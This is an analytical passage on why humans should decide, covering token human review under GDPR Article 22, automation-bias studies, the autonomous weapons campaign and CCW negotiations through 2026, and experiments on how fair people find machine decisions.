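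California's rule covers far fewer decisions than Article 22. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and the assignment of work, and protected contractors. Supporters of California's rule also attach it to different values. In *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), the governor speaks of people having a voice in decisions about their future, and the union leader Lorena Gonzalez speaks of human oversight and putting workers first. Trade unions have members to mobilise and are used to challenging dismissals, so they may enforce the rule more energetically than privacy regulators have enforced theirs.

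### What "solely" leaves out

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can avoid it through token review. If an official just clicks "approve", the decision is human on paper, and the claimant gets neither a real human decision nor the safeguards for automated ones.

European regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines issued in 2017 and revised in 2018. They said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Courts have sometimes enforced these requirements. In 2021 a Dutch court accepted Uber's account that its staff had reviewed the cases of drivers it had removed for alleged fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered that review little more than symbolic and held that the decisions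 were automated. The courts disagreed about how much the staff had done, which an outsider could hardly have judged from a dismissal letter.

Poland provides a rare figure for how often officials change a computer's result. From 2014 its job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the group, but Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Clerks cited lack of time and fear of having to justify themselves to supervisors. The software is unlikely to have been right in nearly all the other cases, because it sorted people on the basis of a short questionnaire.

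Austria's employment service planned a similar system. The data protection authority stopped it in 2020, and a court then lifted the ban because counsellors would have the final say. After the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's highest administrative court sent the case back in December 2023 for the lower court to examine whether counsellors would in practice rely heavily on the computer's result. This is a better test than asking whether a human was present, but it requires evidence about how people behave, and judges often have to decide before that evidence exists.

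### Do reviewers correct the machine?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, while others require officials to have discretion or to make a meaningful contribution to the decision. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the official who signs.

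In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in about 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in about 46 per cent.

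Suppose software wrongly refused 5 benefits claimants in every 100. If the officials reviewing its decisions behaved like the least experienced radiologists, they would correct one of the five refusals. Officials as good as the most experienced radiologists would correct about two. Officials might do better than this, because a wrong date of birth may be easier to spot than a mistake about an ambiguous image. They might also do worse, because radiologists have trained for years and those in the study knew that researchers were studying their work.

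A reviewer can also turn a correct result into a wrong one. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, as officials do when they decide claims. People tended to improve results when they were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This fits the view that accuracy will stop being an argument for human review as AI improves.

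Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) found a similar pattern in court records of American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better, but a rule that merely requires a human decision cannot ensure that one of these judges makes it.

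Other studies are more favourable to human reviewers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and found that people did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Reviewers may defer to advice in general, which would also make a second person's signature a weaker check on a purely human decision.

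Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. The fault caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff had not been told about it, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

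### Can agencies design better review?

Defenders of human review can reply that these experiments mostly test bad arrangements. A person who sees the computer's answer first, has little other information and gains nothing by disagreeing will usually agree. The Allegheny staff did better because they knew things the score left out, and California's requirement to corroborate a dismissal could have a similar effect if managers use evidence from outside the system.

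Changing the order of work can also help. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested designs that force people to think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by making them give their own answer first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an agency would have to require staff to use a system they disliked. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

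Agencies could also test reviewers the way airports test screeners, using software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags. A benefits agency could mix a few deliberately wrong refusals into each reviewer's files and correct them before any letter went out. If reviewers missed most of them, the agency would know its review was a token one. The share of wrong refusals caught would give regulators a much better measure of review than the number of signatures.

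The main obstacle is cost. Suppose an agency refuses 20,000 claims a year and an official works 1,600 hours a year. Reviewing each refusal for 5 minutes takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly one official's time. At 45 minutes each, the reviews take 15,000 hours and require more than nine officials. The agency probably bought the software to avoid employing those nine people, and the word "solely" in the law allows it to employ only one.

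Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its reviewers can do what it claims they will do. It would then need approval through a democratic process before going ahead. Like the institutional reading, this shifts much of the human decision from the claimant's file to the choice of system, but it would also test the case-by-case reading. Article 22 does not require organisations to publish how often reviewers change a result, so token review tends to come to light only when someone sues or campaigners obtain the figures.

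## Which arguments have carried the campaign against autonomous weapons?

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have debated since 2013 why a human should decide, a question that governments copying European data protection law rarely had to debate. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Opponents of these weapons want the human-authority norm to govern decisions to kill, and they have tried attaching it to several host norms. Votes and negotiated texts give some idea of which hosts governments will accept.

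The person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone whose pilot chooses each target is not an autonomous weapon, however much software it carries. Autonomous weapons do not need AI. Some missile defences have picked their own targets for decades, and Israel's Harpy munition circles until it detects a radar, then dives on it.

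### Why campaigners first reused the landmine argument

Opponents of landmines had won by arguing that a mine can't tell a soldier from a farmer, and opponents of cluster munitions had already reused the argument successfully. It seemed to fit autonomous weapons too, because nobody needs to be looking at the victim when a mine or an autonomous weapon goes off. Human Rights Watch also helped to run the campaigns against both landmines and autonomous weapons.

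It also offered a legal short cut. The principle of distinction, which requires armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers, also forbids weapons that can't be aimed at a specific military target or whose effects can't be confined to one. If autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by nature, they are already unlawful, and a treaty would only spell out what states accepted long ago.

Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), trace the argument that these weapons endanger civilians through the campaign's early years. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control warned of this danger in the first sentence of its founding statement in 2009. When Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2011, it mainly asked whether the weapons were "inherently indiscriminate". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch went on to coordinate, still gave most prominence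 to the danger to civilians in 2019.

Campaigners had good grounds for arguing that software can't reliably tell civilians from combatants, because a camera can't see that someone is a civilian. A man running towards a checkpoint with a bundle might be attacking it or bringing a wounded child to the medics, and a soldier may guess which from his face and the shouting behind him. Rosert and Sauer agree that neither current nor foreseeable software understands social situations well enough to make such judgements.

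### The proposal to put dignity first

Rosert and Sauer nevertheless think the campaign should rely less on the argument, mainly because it could stop being true. Better sensors and software might one day distinguish civilians as well as a human commander does. They consider this unlikely but not impossible, and opponents of a ban already use the possibility to draw campaigners into debates about machines nobody has built.

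Critics of the argument from civilian risk also object to what it implies about soldiers. If the only wrong is the risk to civilians, then a weapon that reliably kills only enemy soldiers is acceptable. Governments could also address the risk to civilians by restricting autonomous weapons to marked zones or the high seas, where there are few civilians, without ever agreeing to a ban.

Their alternative is to put human dignity at the centre and require, at a minimum, that humans always make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. They give the familiar reasons that the victim becomes a data point and that the machine has no conception of what it means to take a life. These reasons apply to soldiers as much as to civilians, and making the machines more accurate does not address them. The argument still has to withstand the philosophical objections, such as Kahn's case of the officer with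 the more accurate machines.

Rosert and Sauer answer several objections to their strategy, including that dignity is too vague. They reply that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, yet the laws of war depend on them. This is fair, but military lawyers have spent decades applying those terms to real attacks and have little practice deciding whether an attack on an enemy soldier respects his dignity.

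They answer the objection that a dead man doesn't care what killed him by quoting Asaro, who calls deaths nobody decided on "meaningless and arbitrary". They think the lack of a human decision matters even more to the society that does the killing. If no soldier has to live with having killed, that society may lose touch with humanitarian norms. Unlike the worry about civilians, this one would remain, and might grow, as the weapons improved. They offer no direct evidence for this prediction.

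Some campaigners try to combine morality with law by invoking the Martens Clause. The clause dates from the Hague rules of 1899 and protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Human Rights Watch built a 2018 report around it. Rosert and Sauer think this approach is worthwhile, but worry that because lawyers dispute the clause's meaning, invoking it will start another legal argument and distract from a simpler moral point.

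The most practical objection is that governments were holding their talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which deals with the laws of war, where dignity isn't a central concept. Rosert and Sauer conceded this, but replied that dignity carries weight elsewhere in the United Nations and that the talks would quite likely leave the CCW anyway. The talks haven't left, so the objection has proved more serious than it looked in 2019.

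### What the comparison with lasers and landmines suggested

In 2020, Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers and landmines. They concluded that campaigners had copied earlier successes too closely, because autonomy differs from the weapons that states had already banned.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons, as of 2020 |
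|---|---|---|---|
| Typical injury | Permanent blindness | Loss of a limb | None in particular |
| Rule campaigners relied on | Unnecessary suffering | Distinction | Distinction, though some uses might comply with it |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | No clear leader |
| Outcome | Ban within the CCW | Ban in a separate treaty | Talks within the CCW |

Unlike lasers and mines, which are objects, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. An army might make a remotely piloted drone autonomous by changing its software, and the drone would look the same. This makes it hard to say what a ban would cover. Campaigners also lack the kind of pictures that helped them against mines, because an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a piloted one.

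The name "killer robots" was meant to simplify the issue. It attracted the press, which often illustrates the subject with the Terminator, but it also made the weapons sound like science fiction. Opponents of the campaign could then dismiss the talks as premature, much as delegates in the 1970s had thought lasers less urgent than napalm.

Rosert and Sauer make three recommendations:

- Stress human dignity more than the danger to civilians.
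- Demand a legal duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a type of weapon.
- Press the CCW's members to decide by majority vote.

A duty to keep human control suits weapons that are hard to define, because it applies whatever the weapon looks like. The campaign had already begun to adopt this idea in a 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty. The advice on voting is based on the observation that the CCW decides by consensus out of tradition, and that the convention doesn't necessarily require it.

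They acknowledge that the comparison is limited. It covers two successes and one unfinished campaign, so it can't show how much any one part of a strategy contributes. Two of their recommendations are also less compatible than they seem. Their version of dignity requires a human to make each decision to kill, as does the case-by-case reading of the norm. But a duty of control might allow the weapon to choose its targets if humans have set strict enough limits, which is closer to the institutional reading.

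### How much control is meaningful?

Campaigners usually express the duty as "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. In a 2016 paper, Article 36 divided the idea into four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

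Suppose an officer sends a munition to search two square kilometres of open country for tanks over the next twenty minutes. She has checked that the area has no farms or roads, and she can call the munition back. Another officer releases the same munition over a whole province for a week. Neither approves individual strikes, so both have given up control if control requires case-by-case approval. But if control means setting limits whose consequences one can foresee, the first officer has kept much of it.

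Governments have preferred looser wording. United States policy since 2012 has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate. Delegates to the UN expert group were still arguing in September 2025 over what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant (Reaching Critical Will, 2025). There is a reasonable case for such flexibility, since a ship under missile attack at sea has seconds to respond and is unlikely to have civilians nearby.

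Token human review can also satisfy a loosely worded duty of human control. In 2024 the Israeli publication +972 Magazine reported that officers in Gaza often spent about twenty seconds on each person marked as a target by a system named Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the account. Such a system is not an autonomous weapon, because a human authorises every strike, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it. A duty of meaningful control would cover it only if negotiators applied the duty to all weapons and specified what counts as meaningful.

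### The principles of 2018 and 2019

In August 2018 the CCW's expert group, which represents the member states, agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". Rosert and Sauer counted five that were legal and none that mentioned dignity. The group did say in its report that "ethical perspectives" should guide its work, along with the laws of war.

In 2019 the CCW's members, including Russia and the United States, adopted eleven principles. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle rests on the same idea as ministerial responsibility, and it would still apply to a weapon that never made a mistake.

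The principle of accountability requires less than campaigners want, however. A government can comply by naming the commander who launched the weapon as responsible for whatever the weapon does, just as Australian drafters name a minister as responsible for a computer's decisions. Governments may have accepted the principle so readily because it didn't stop them from building any weapons.

### The General Assembly and the campaign's newer arguments

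In 2023 supporters of a treaty took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. That October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new law, and Guterres urged states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as Stop Killer Robots recorded. In December the Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, with 152 votes in favour. The resolution refers to ethical concerns as well as humanitarian, legal, security and technological ones, and asks for governments' views on the role of humans in the use of force.

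Not all governments that supported the resolution relied on dignity. Computer Weekly reports that Egypt's representative wanted to preserve human responsibility and accountability for lethal force, whatever the weapon. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which considers disarmament questions before the full Assembly.

Support has hardly changed since. In the committee, 164 states backed the 2023 text and 161 its successor. Stop Killer Robots reported 156 in November 2025 (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) and 163 in October 2026 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Each total is more than four-fifths of the UN's members, far above the one third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a tipping point. But voting for a resolution commits a state to much less than joining a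 treaty does, because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters aren't binding.

Human Rights Watch (2024) lists fifteen states that abstained that year, including Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. All five border Russia and might need every weapon they can get. All but Ukraine have since left the landmine treaty.

Stop Killer Robots has broadened its case and now presents "digital dehumanisation" as an issue in its own right, alongside race, gender and the role of tech workers. The idea is close to dignity, but it connects weapons with the software that sorts people in other parts of life. A shared name might help with the difficulty Carpenter found when an issue falls between several networks of advocates.

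Human Rights Watch also argues, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard's human rights clinic, that autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, and the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. Human rights law applies in peacetime, so the argument covers police forces and border guards as well as armies. It also makes the campaign less dependent on the disputed meaning of "dignity". Parts of the argument could stop applying, though, because engineers might reduce bias, and a court could give a victim's family a remedy if the law made a commander liable.

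The campaign's current demands seem to reflect both the norm it first appealed to and the one it appealed to later. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that humans can't meaningfully control and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. The ICRC (2026) also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly. It would limit the others to objects that are military by nature, so they could attack a tank, for example, but not a house that soldiers are using.

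The danger to civilians is enough to justify a ban on unpredictable weapons, but not on accurate weapons that target only enemy soldiers. To justify banning those too, campaigners need an argument from dignity or something like it. So dignity affects what the campaign asks for, even though it isn't the campaign's only message.

### What survived in the expert group's text

From 2024 to 2026 the expert group drafted elements of a possible treaty. Its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" of provisionally agreed wording. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

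The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026 and adopted its final report by consensus, as the transcript of a later meeting confirms (UN, 2026). The 128 countries (Arab News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026) agreed that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and they included restrictions on weapons that can't comply.

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It covers only the laws of war, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. This leaves out the human rights law on which Human Rights Watch had built its newer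 case.

Those last deletions matter for control because an officer can't foresee what an unpredictable weapon will do, and investigators need some record of why it fired. The negotiators kept the words "human control" but removed several conditions that would have specified what it requires.

The UN transcript of the session shows that Turkey's delegate went further, stating Turkey's understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. If other governments read the text the same way, they have agreed to no more than the laws of war already require.

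### The case for autonomous weapons

Opponents of a ban also make a humanitarian argument. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot needn't fire first to protect itself and doesn't kill out of fear or revenge. Proponents of autonomous weapons also expect them to be more precise. If they are right, insisting on a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths, which would be a problem for a campaign that began by invoking civilians.

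Whether autonomous weapons would reduce civilian deaths depends on how often armies would use them. In an invented example, soldiers kill 10 civilians in 100 attacks, and autonomous weapons halve that rate. If the new weapons are so cheap and safe for the attacker that commanders launch three times as many attacks, 15 civilians die. Rosert and Sauer report a related worry, that governments will go to war more readily if they expect fewer casualties of their own. But some of the extra attacks might shorten a war, so total civilian deaths could rise or fall.

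Autonomous weapons also have purely military advantages. A remotely piloted drone may fail when the enemy jams its radio link, whereas an autonomous one can finish the attack. The autonomous drone also reacts without waiting for an operator and needs fewer staff. A government that gave up these advantages would want to be sure its rivals had too, but inspectors can't easily tell from outside whether a drone is autonomous. No choice of host norm solves this problem, though requiring records of each attack might help.

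The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and a commander who uses one that can't distinguish civilians from combatants is breaking them. Some governments add that new law is therefore unnecessary. But existing law doesn't clearly settle whether an accurate weapon may kill soldiers without a human decision, which is the question that divides the two sides.

### The review conference of November 2026

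The CCW's members had to decide in November 2026 whether to turn the expert group's text into a treaty. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the proposal did not win consensus.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Early on 21 November, the delegates compromised: the expert group will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Guterres's 2026 deadline will therefore pass without a treaty.

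Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because states have moved from drafting elements of an instrument to developing one, but opponents of binding rules have made no concession that would stop them from refusing such rules in 2028.

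Ukraine's position had apparently changed since its abstention in 2024. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian, lists it among the countries that supported a protocol or would accept one. So a pressing military need doesn't always lead a government to reject regulation. Ukraine might expect a protocol not to restrict its own weapons, or might want to side against Russia.

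### Do the slow talks count against the arguments?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for thirteen years without producing a treaty. The landmine campaign took five years to get one, and the second attempt to ban blinding lasers took nine. The consensus rule and the weapons' military value explain the delay better than the idea that dignity and accountability are poor principles to attach a new norm to.

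Human Rights Watch counted 70 of the 128 CCW members in favour of negotiations in September 2026. That would be enough to win a simple majority vote (65) but not a two-thirds vote (86). The roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules in November might have won either vote, if enough of them were CCW members.

Majority voting would not have brought Russia or the United States into a treaty, however, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. The blinding laser ban passed under the same consensus rule, on the basis of a norm that protects soldiers. The United States first opposed that ban and later became a leading supporter. Armed forces had little use for lasers designed to blind, but they badly want autonomous weapons. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the reluctant countries are those that have the technology.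 Consensus lets these countries block a treaty, but they do so because the weapons have military value.

Support for negotiations also grew quickly without any obvious change in the arguments. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate. By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), and the following month it reached 76. During that year the draft text neared completion, the mandate of the group drafting it was running out, and reports of autonomous weapons in use multiplied. Any of these could have persuaded governments that it was time to choose a side.

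The expert group's text is better evidence about the principles the norm is attached to than the pace of its talks is, since every clause faced the same vetoes and military interests. The laws of war and human control survived the negotiations, as accountability had in 2019, while ethics and human rights law did not. This is partly because the CCW's members can easily say that human rights belong in another forum. Another reason may be that a rule against killing people by machine would take away a weapon, whereas a promise that somebody will answer for its use would not.

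Rosert and Sauer's advice has not been fully tried. Even in November 2026, the UN human rights office was warning that machines might be unable to make the complex assessments that the law requires, an argument that might no longer hold if machines improved. If the talks fail again in 2028, supporters could take the text out of the CCW, as happened with landmines. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against this because only 30 CCW members then backed a ban and no influential government was leading them. Supporters are now numerous enough, but Austria, which introduced the Assembly's resolutions, has much less influence over the main producers than France or Britain had when they came out against landmines in 1997.

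## Which reasons for human decisions persuade people?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons appeal to dignity partly because they expect people to react viscerally to the thought of a machine deciding to kill. Researchers can test such expectations with experiments. Typically, participants read a short invented story in which either a person or a machine makes a decision, then rate how fair or respectful the treatment was. Researchers assign the versions at random, so a clear difference in average ratings probably comes from the change of decision-maker.

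These experiments mostly show what people dislike about machine decisions, not which arguments would persuade them to demand a human decision-maker. A person may feel that software treated them like an object but still prefer it after learning that officials make more mistakes.

### Dignity and feeling like an object

In an experiment reported in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), Bankins, Formosa and colleagues asked 446 North American adults to imagine working for an invented firm. Either a manager or an algorithm used the same data to decide whether to hire, train, promote or dismiss them, give them a bonus or allocate them work. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how respectfully the decision-maker had treated them and how dehumanising the treatment was. One statement on the dehumanisation scale, that the decision-maker "is treating me as if I were an object", is very close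 to the German object formula.

A largely overlapping team did the same for medicine with 478 participants in *Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022). In some stories, a health professional or an app diagnosed an illness, such as skin cancer, or found nothing. In others, the professional or app decided who would receive a kidney or a ventilator. The researchers counted a diagnosis as the favourable result because it explained the patient's symptoms.

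| Decision | Rating (1 to 5) | Human, favourable | Machine, favourable | Human, unfavourable | Machine, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Respect | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 2.92 |
| Personnel | Dehumanisation | 2.53 | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.62 |
| Diagnosis | Respect | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Diagnosis | Dehumanisation | 2.50 | 3.17 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Kidney or ventilator | Respect | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
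| Kidney or ventilator | Dehumanisation | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

Participants found the machine more dehumanising in every comparison. Even those who received a kidney or ventilator from an app felt more dehumanised than those refused one by a human. This is good evidence for the dignity argument, because people who got what they wanted had no reason to resent the decision-maker.

The ratings of respect support it less. An advocate of human decisions cares most about refusals, but when the firm's decision was unfavourable, the difference between the manager and the algorithm was not statistically significant, and the same was true when participants were refused a kidney or ventilator. In the personnel experiment, people felt more respected by an algorithm that favoured them than by a manager who didn't. An unfavourable decision by the manager lowered the rating by 0.82 points compared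 with a favourable one, while replacing the manager with an algorithm lowered it by only another 0.14. The result also mattered more than the decision-maker for kidneys and ventilators, but for diagnosis the app lowered the rating more than the lack of a diagnosis did.

Participants also explained their ratings in their own words. For unfavourable decisions by the algorithm, Bankins and colleagues found that the most common complaint, at 18 per cent of the comments they coded, was that it had used the wrong data or missed something relevant. Better software could address that complaint. The next most common, at 14 per cent, was that an algorithm shouldn't make such a decision at all. Some people thought a machine could be neither respectful nor disrespectful, and others praised it for being unbiased. Human decisions also drew criticism, and one participant in the medical experiment who was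 refused by a person felt like "a number in an equation".

Neither team told participants how accurate the machine was. Formosa and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people thought the AI was better or worse than a human at these tasks, so what looks like injured dignity may partly be an expectation of mistakes. The teams also dropped everyone who failed attention checks, about a third of those recruited, and the remaining participants were only imagining a refusal.

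### Does a hearing close the gap?

The best evidence on the right to be heard comes from Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a man named John Smith, who loses every time. An arbitrator refuses him a refund for a camera, a court denies him bail on a drugs charge, or he receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied three things at random:

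- whether a human or an algorithm decided
- whether John had a hearing
- whether an outsider could follow the reasoning, which in the clearer version worked like a flowchart.

Participants were told that both the human and the algorithm were highly accurate, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair. On average, the algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing added 0.30 points and clear reasoning added 0.31. When the bail story was repeated with 5,086 people in March 2021, the gap was 0.58 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. The hearing and the clear reasoning again added about 0.3 each.

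A hearing raised the algorithm's score about as much as the human judge's, so participants did not regard speaking to a machine as pointless. In the larger experiment, a human judge scored about 4.6 without a hearing and 4.9 with one, while the algorithm scored 4.1 and 4.3. Even with a hearing, the algorithm scored lower than a human judge who had not listened to John.

Clear reasoning had almost the same effect. If the two effects simply add up, an algorithm that offered both would score about 4.4, level with a human who offered neither. A human who offered both would score about 5.1. So the gap closes only if the machine's procedure is better than the human's. That comparison is quite realistic for a benefits agency, where the alternative to a program that offers both may be an official who decides from the paperwork alone and sends an unclear letter.

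Chen and colleagues also asked participants whether the decision-maker was accurate, had considered all the facts and had understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he could voice his arguments. They then estimated how much of the gap each of these beliefs accounted for. Accuracy accounted for 29 per cent, thoroughness for 27 per cent, understanding for 12 per cent and voice for only 2 per cent. These estimates are valid only if nothing else influenced both the beliefs and the fairness ratings, which the researchers admit they cannot check. If the estimates are roughly right, people prefer a human judge mainly because they expect a better decision, and the reasons closest to Mashaw's and Allan's matter much less.

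The gap was 0.56 points for the prison sentence and 0.35 for the camera refund, a difference small enough to be chance. This also fits poorly with the dignity argument, under which a prison sentence is very different from a refund.

The hearing in these stories was rather primitive, because John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. A program that asked sensible questions about his answers might score better today.

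### Mixed decisions

Most agencies would combine software with officials. Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach (2023) compared four arrangements, from full human discretion to a fully automatic decision, in stories about predictive policing, school admissions and the relocation of refugees. People rated the fully automatic decision least fair. They gave the highest rating to decisions that combined a machine's prediction with a high degree of human involvement, above decisions by humans alone. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference.

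*Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* also reports that, across four online studies, people in the role of job applicants saw selection by algorithm as less fair than selection by humans, whether or not the humans had an algorithm's help.

These results suggest that the public doesn't demand decisions made without machines, which suits both readings of the norm. But participants knew how involved the human was because they read it in the story. A real claimant sees only the letter, so an agency could gain much of the approval with a signature and a sentence about human review. The experiments don't show how people react when they learn that a review was token.

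### Who gets the blame?

Accountability researchers mostly study whom people blame after something goes wrong. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gave people descriptions of fatal accidents in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more. When both did, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. This fits Elish's worry about the moral crumple zone, since a human who shares control can draw attention away from a faulty system.

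In a study of bail decisions, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha (2021) found that participants blamed humans and AI to a similar degree for the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. But participants assigned humans more of some kinds of responsibility, including responsibility for what should happen next. This modestly supports the idea behind ministerial responsibility, that someone has to put things right.

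Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy (2024) found no general tendency to blame a judge less for following an algorithm's advice. People who thought the judge had abdicated responsibility by agreeing with the algorithm blamed the judge more. The public seems able to distinguish making a decision from merely approving one, at least when it knows what happened, so relying on software might not protect ministers from blame.

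None of these experiments involved a minister or tested whether people would accept automatic refusals if a named politician had to answer for them. Ministerial responsibility therefore has less direct evidence behind it than human dignity or the right to be heard.

In the experiment closest to the whole question, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka (2024) asked a large sample of Americans about autonomous weapons. They examined three worries: that the weapons make mistakes, that nobody is responsible for bad outcomes, and that being killed by a machine is undignified. Attitudes depended strongly on how error-prone people believed the weapons to be compared with human-operated ones. There was limited evidence that people who worried about dignity were more opposed. This weakens the case for Rosert and Sauer's advice to put dignity first, though a campaign can also teach people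 to care about something they had not considered.

### Would people still want a human if the machine made fewer mistakes?

Several findings suggest that the public's preference for human decisions depends partly on accuracy, so it would weaken as algorithms became more accurate. The wider research is less clear. Christopher Starke and colleagues (2022) reviewed 58 studies of how fair people find decisions by algorithm. The studies defined and measured fairness in very different ways, and almost all of them came from Western democracies. Even a consistent preference for humans would therefore be weak evidence about most of the countries that would have to adopt the norm.

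A larger review by Xin Qin and colleagues (2025), covering 163 studies and about 82,000 participants, helps to explain why results differ. People preferred AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, only when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by half a standard deviation. On this evidence, accurate software would not be enough to win over a disability claimant who thinks her case needs individual attention. But she might come to think that a program gives her that attention if it asks about her particular symptoms.

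Other research suggests that some of the resistance is hard to overcome. In nine studies by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018), people disliked machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to advice reduced this, but the dislike was still hard to remove. Formosa and colleagues cite a study by a Japanese team, Yokoi and colleagues, in which participants were reluctant to trust a medical AI even when it performed as well as a doctor.

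Natali Helberger, Theo Araujo and Claes de Vreese (2020) surveyed 958 Dutch adults, and most expected AI to decide more fairly than a person. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, in *Who should decide how limited resources are prioritized?*, studied who should rank patients by need and found that people described both staff and computer programs in terms of agency, emotional experience, freedom from bias and freedom from error. Advocates of human authority can appeal to emotion, which people associate with humans, but stressing bias or error may strengthen the case for AI.

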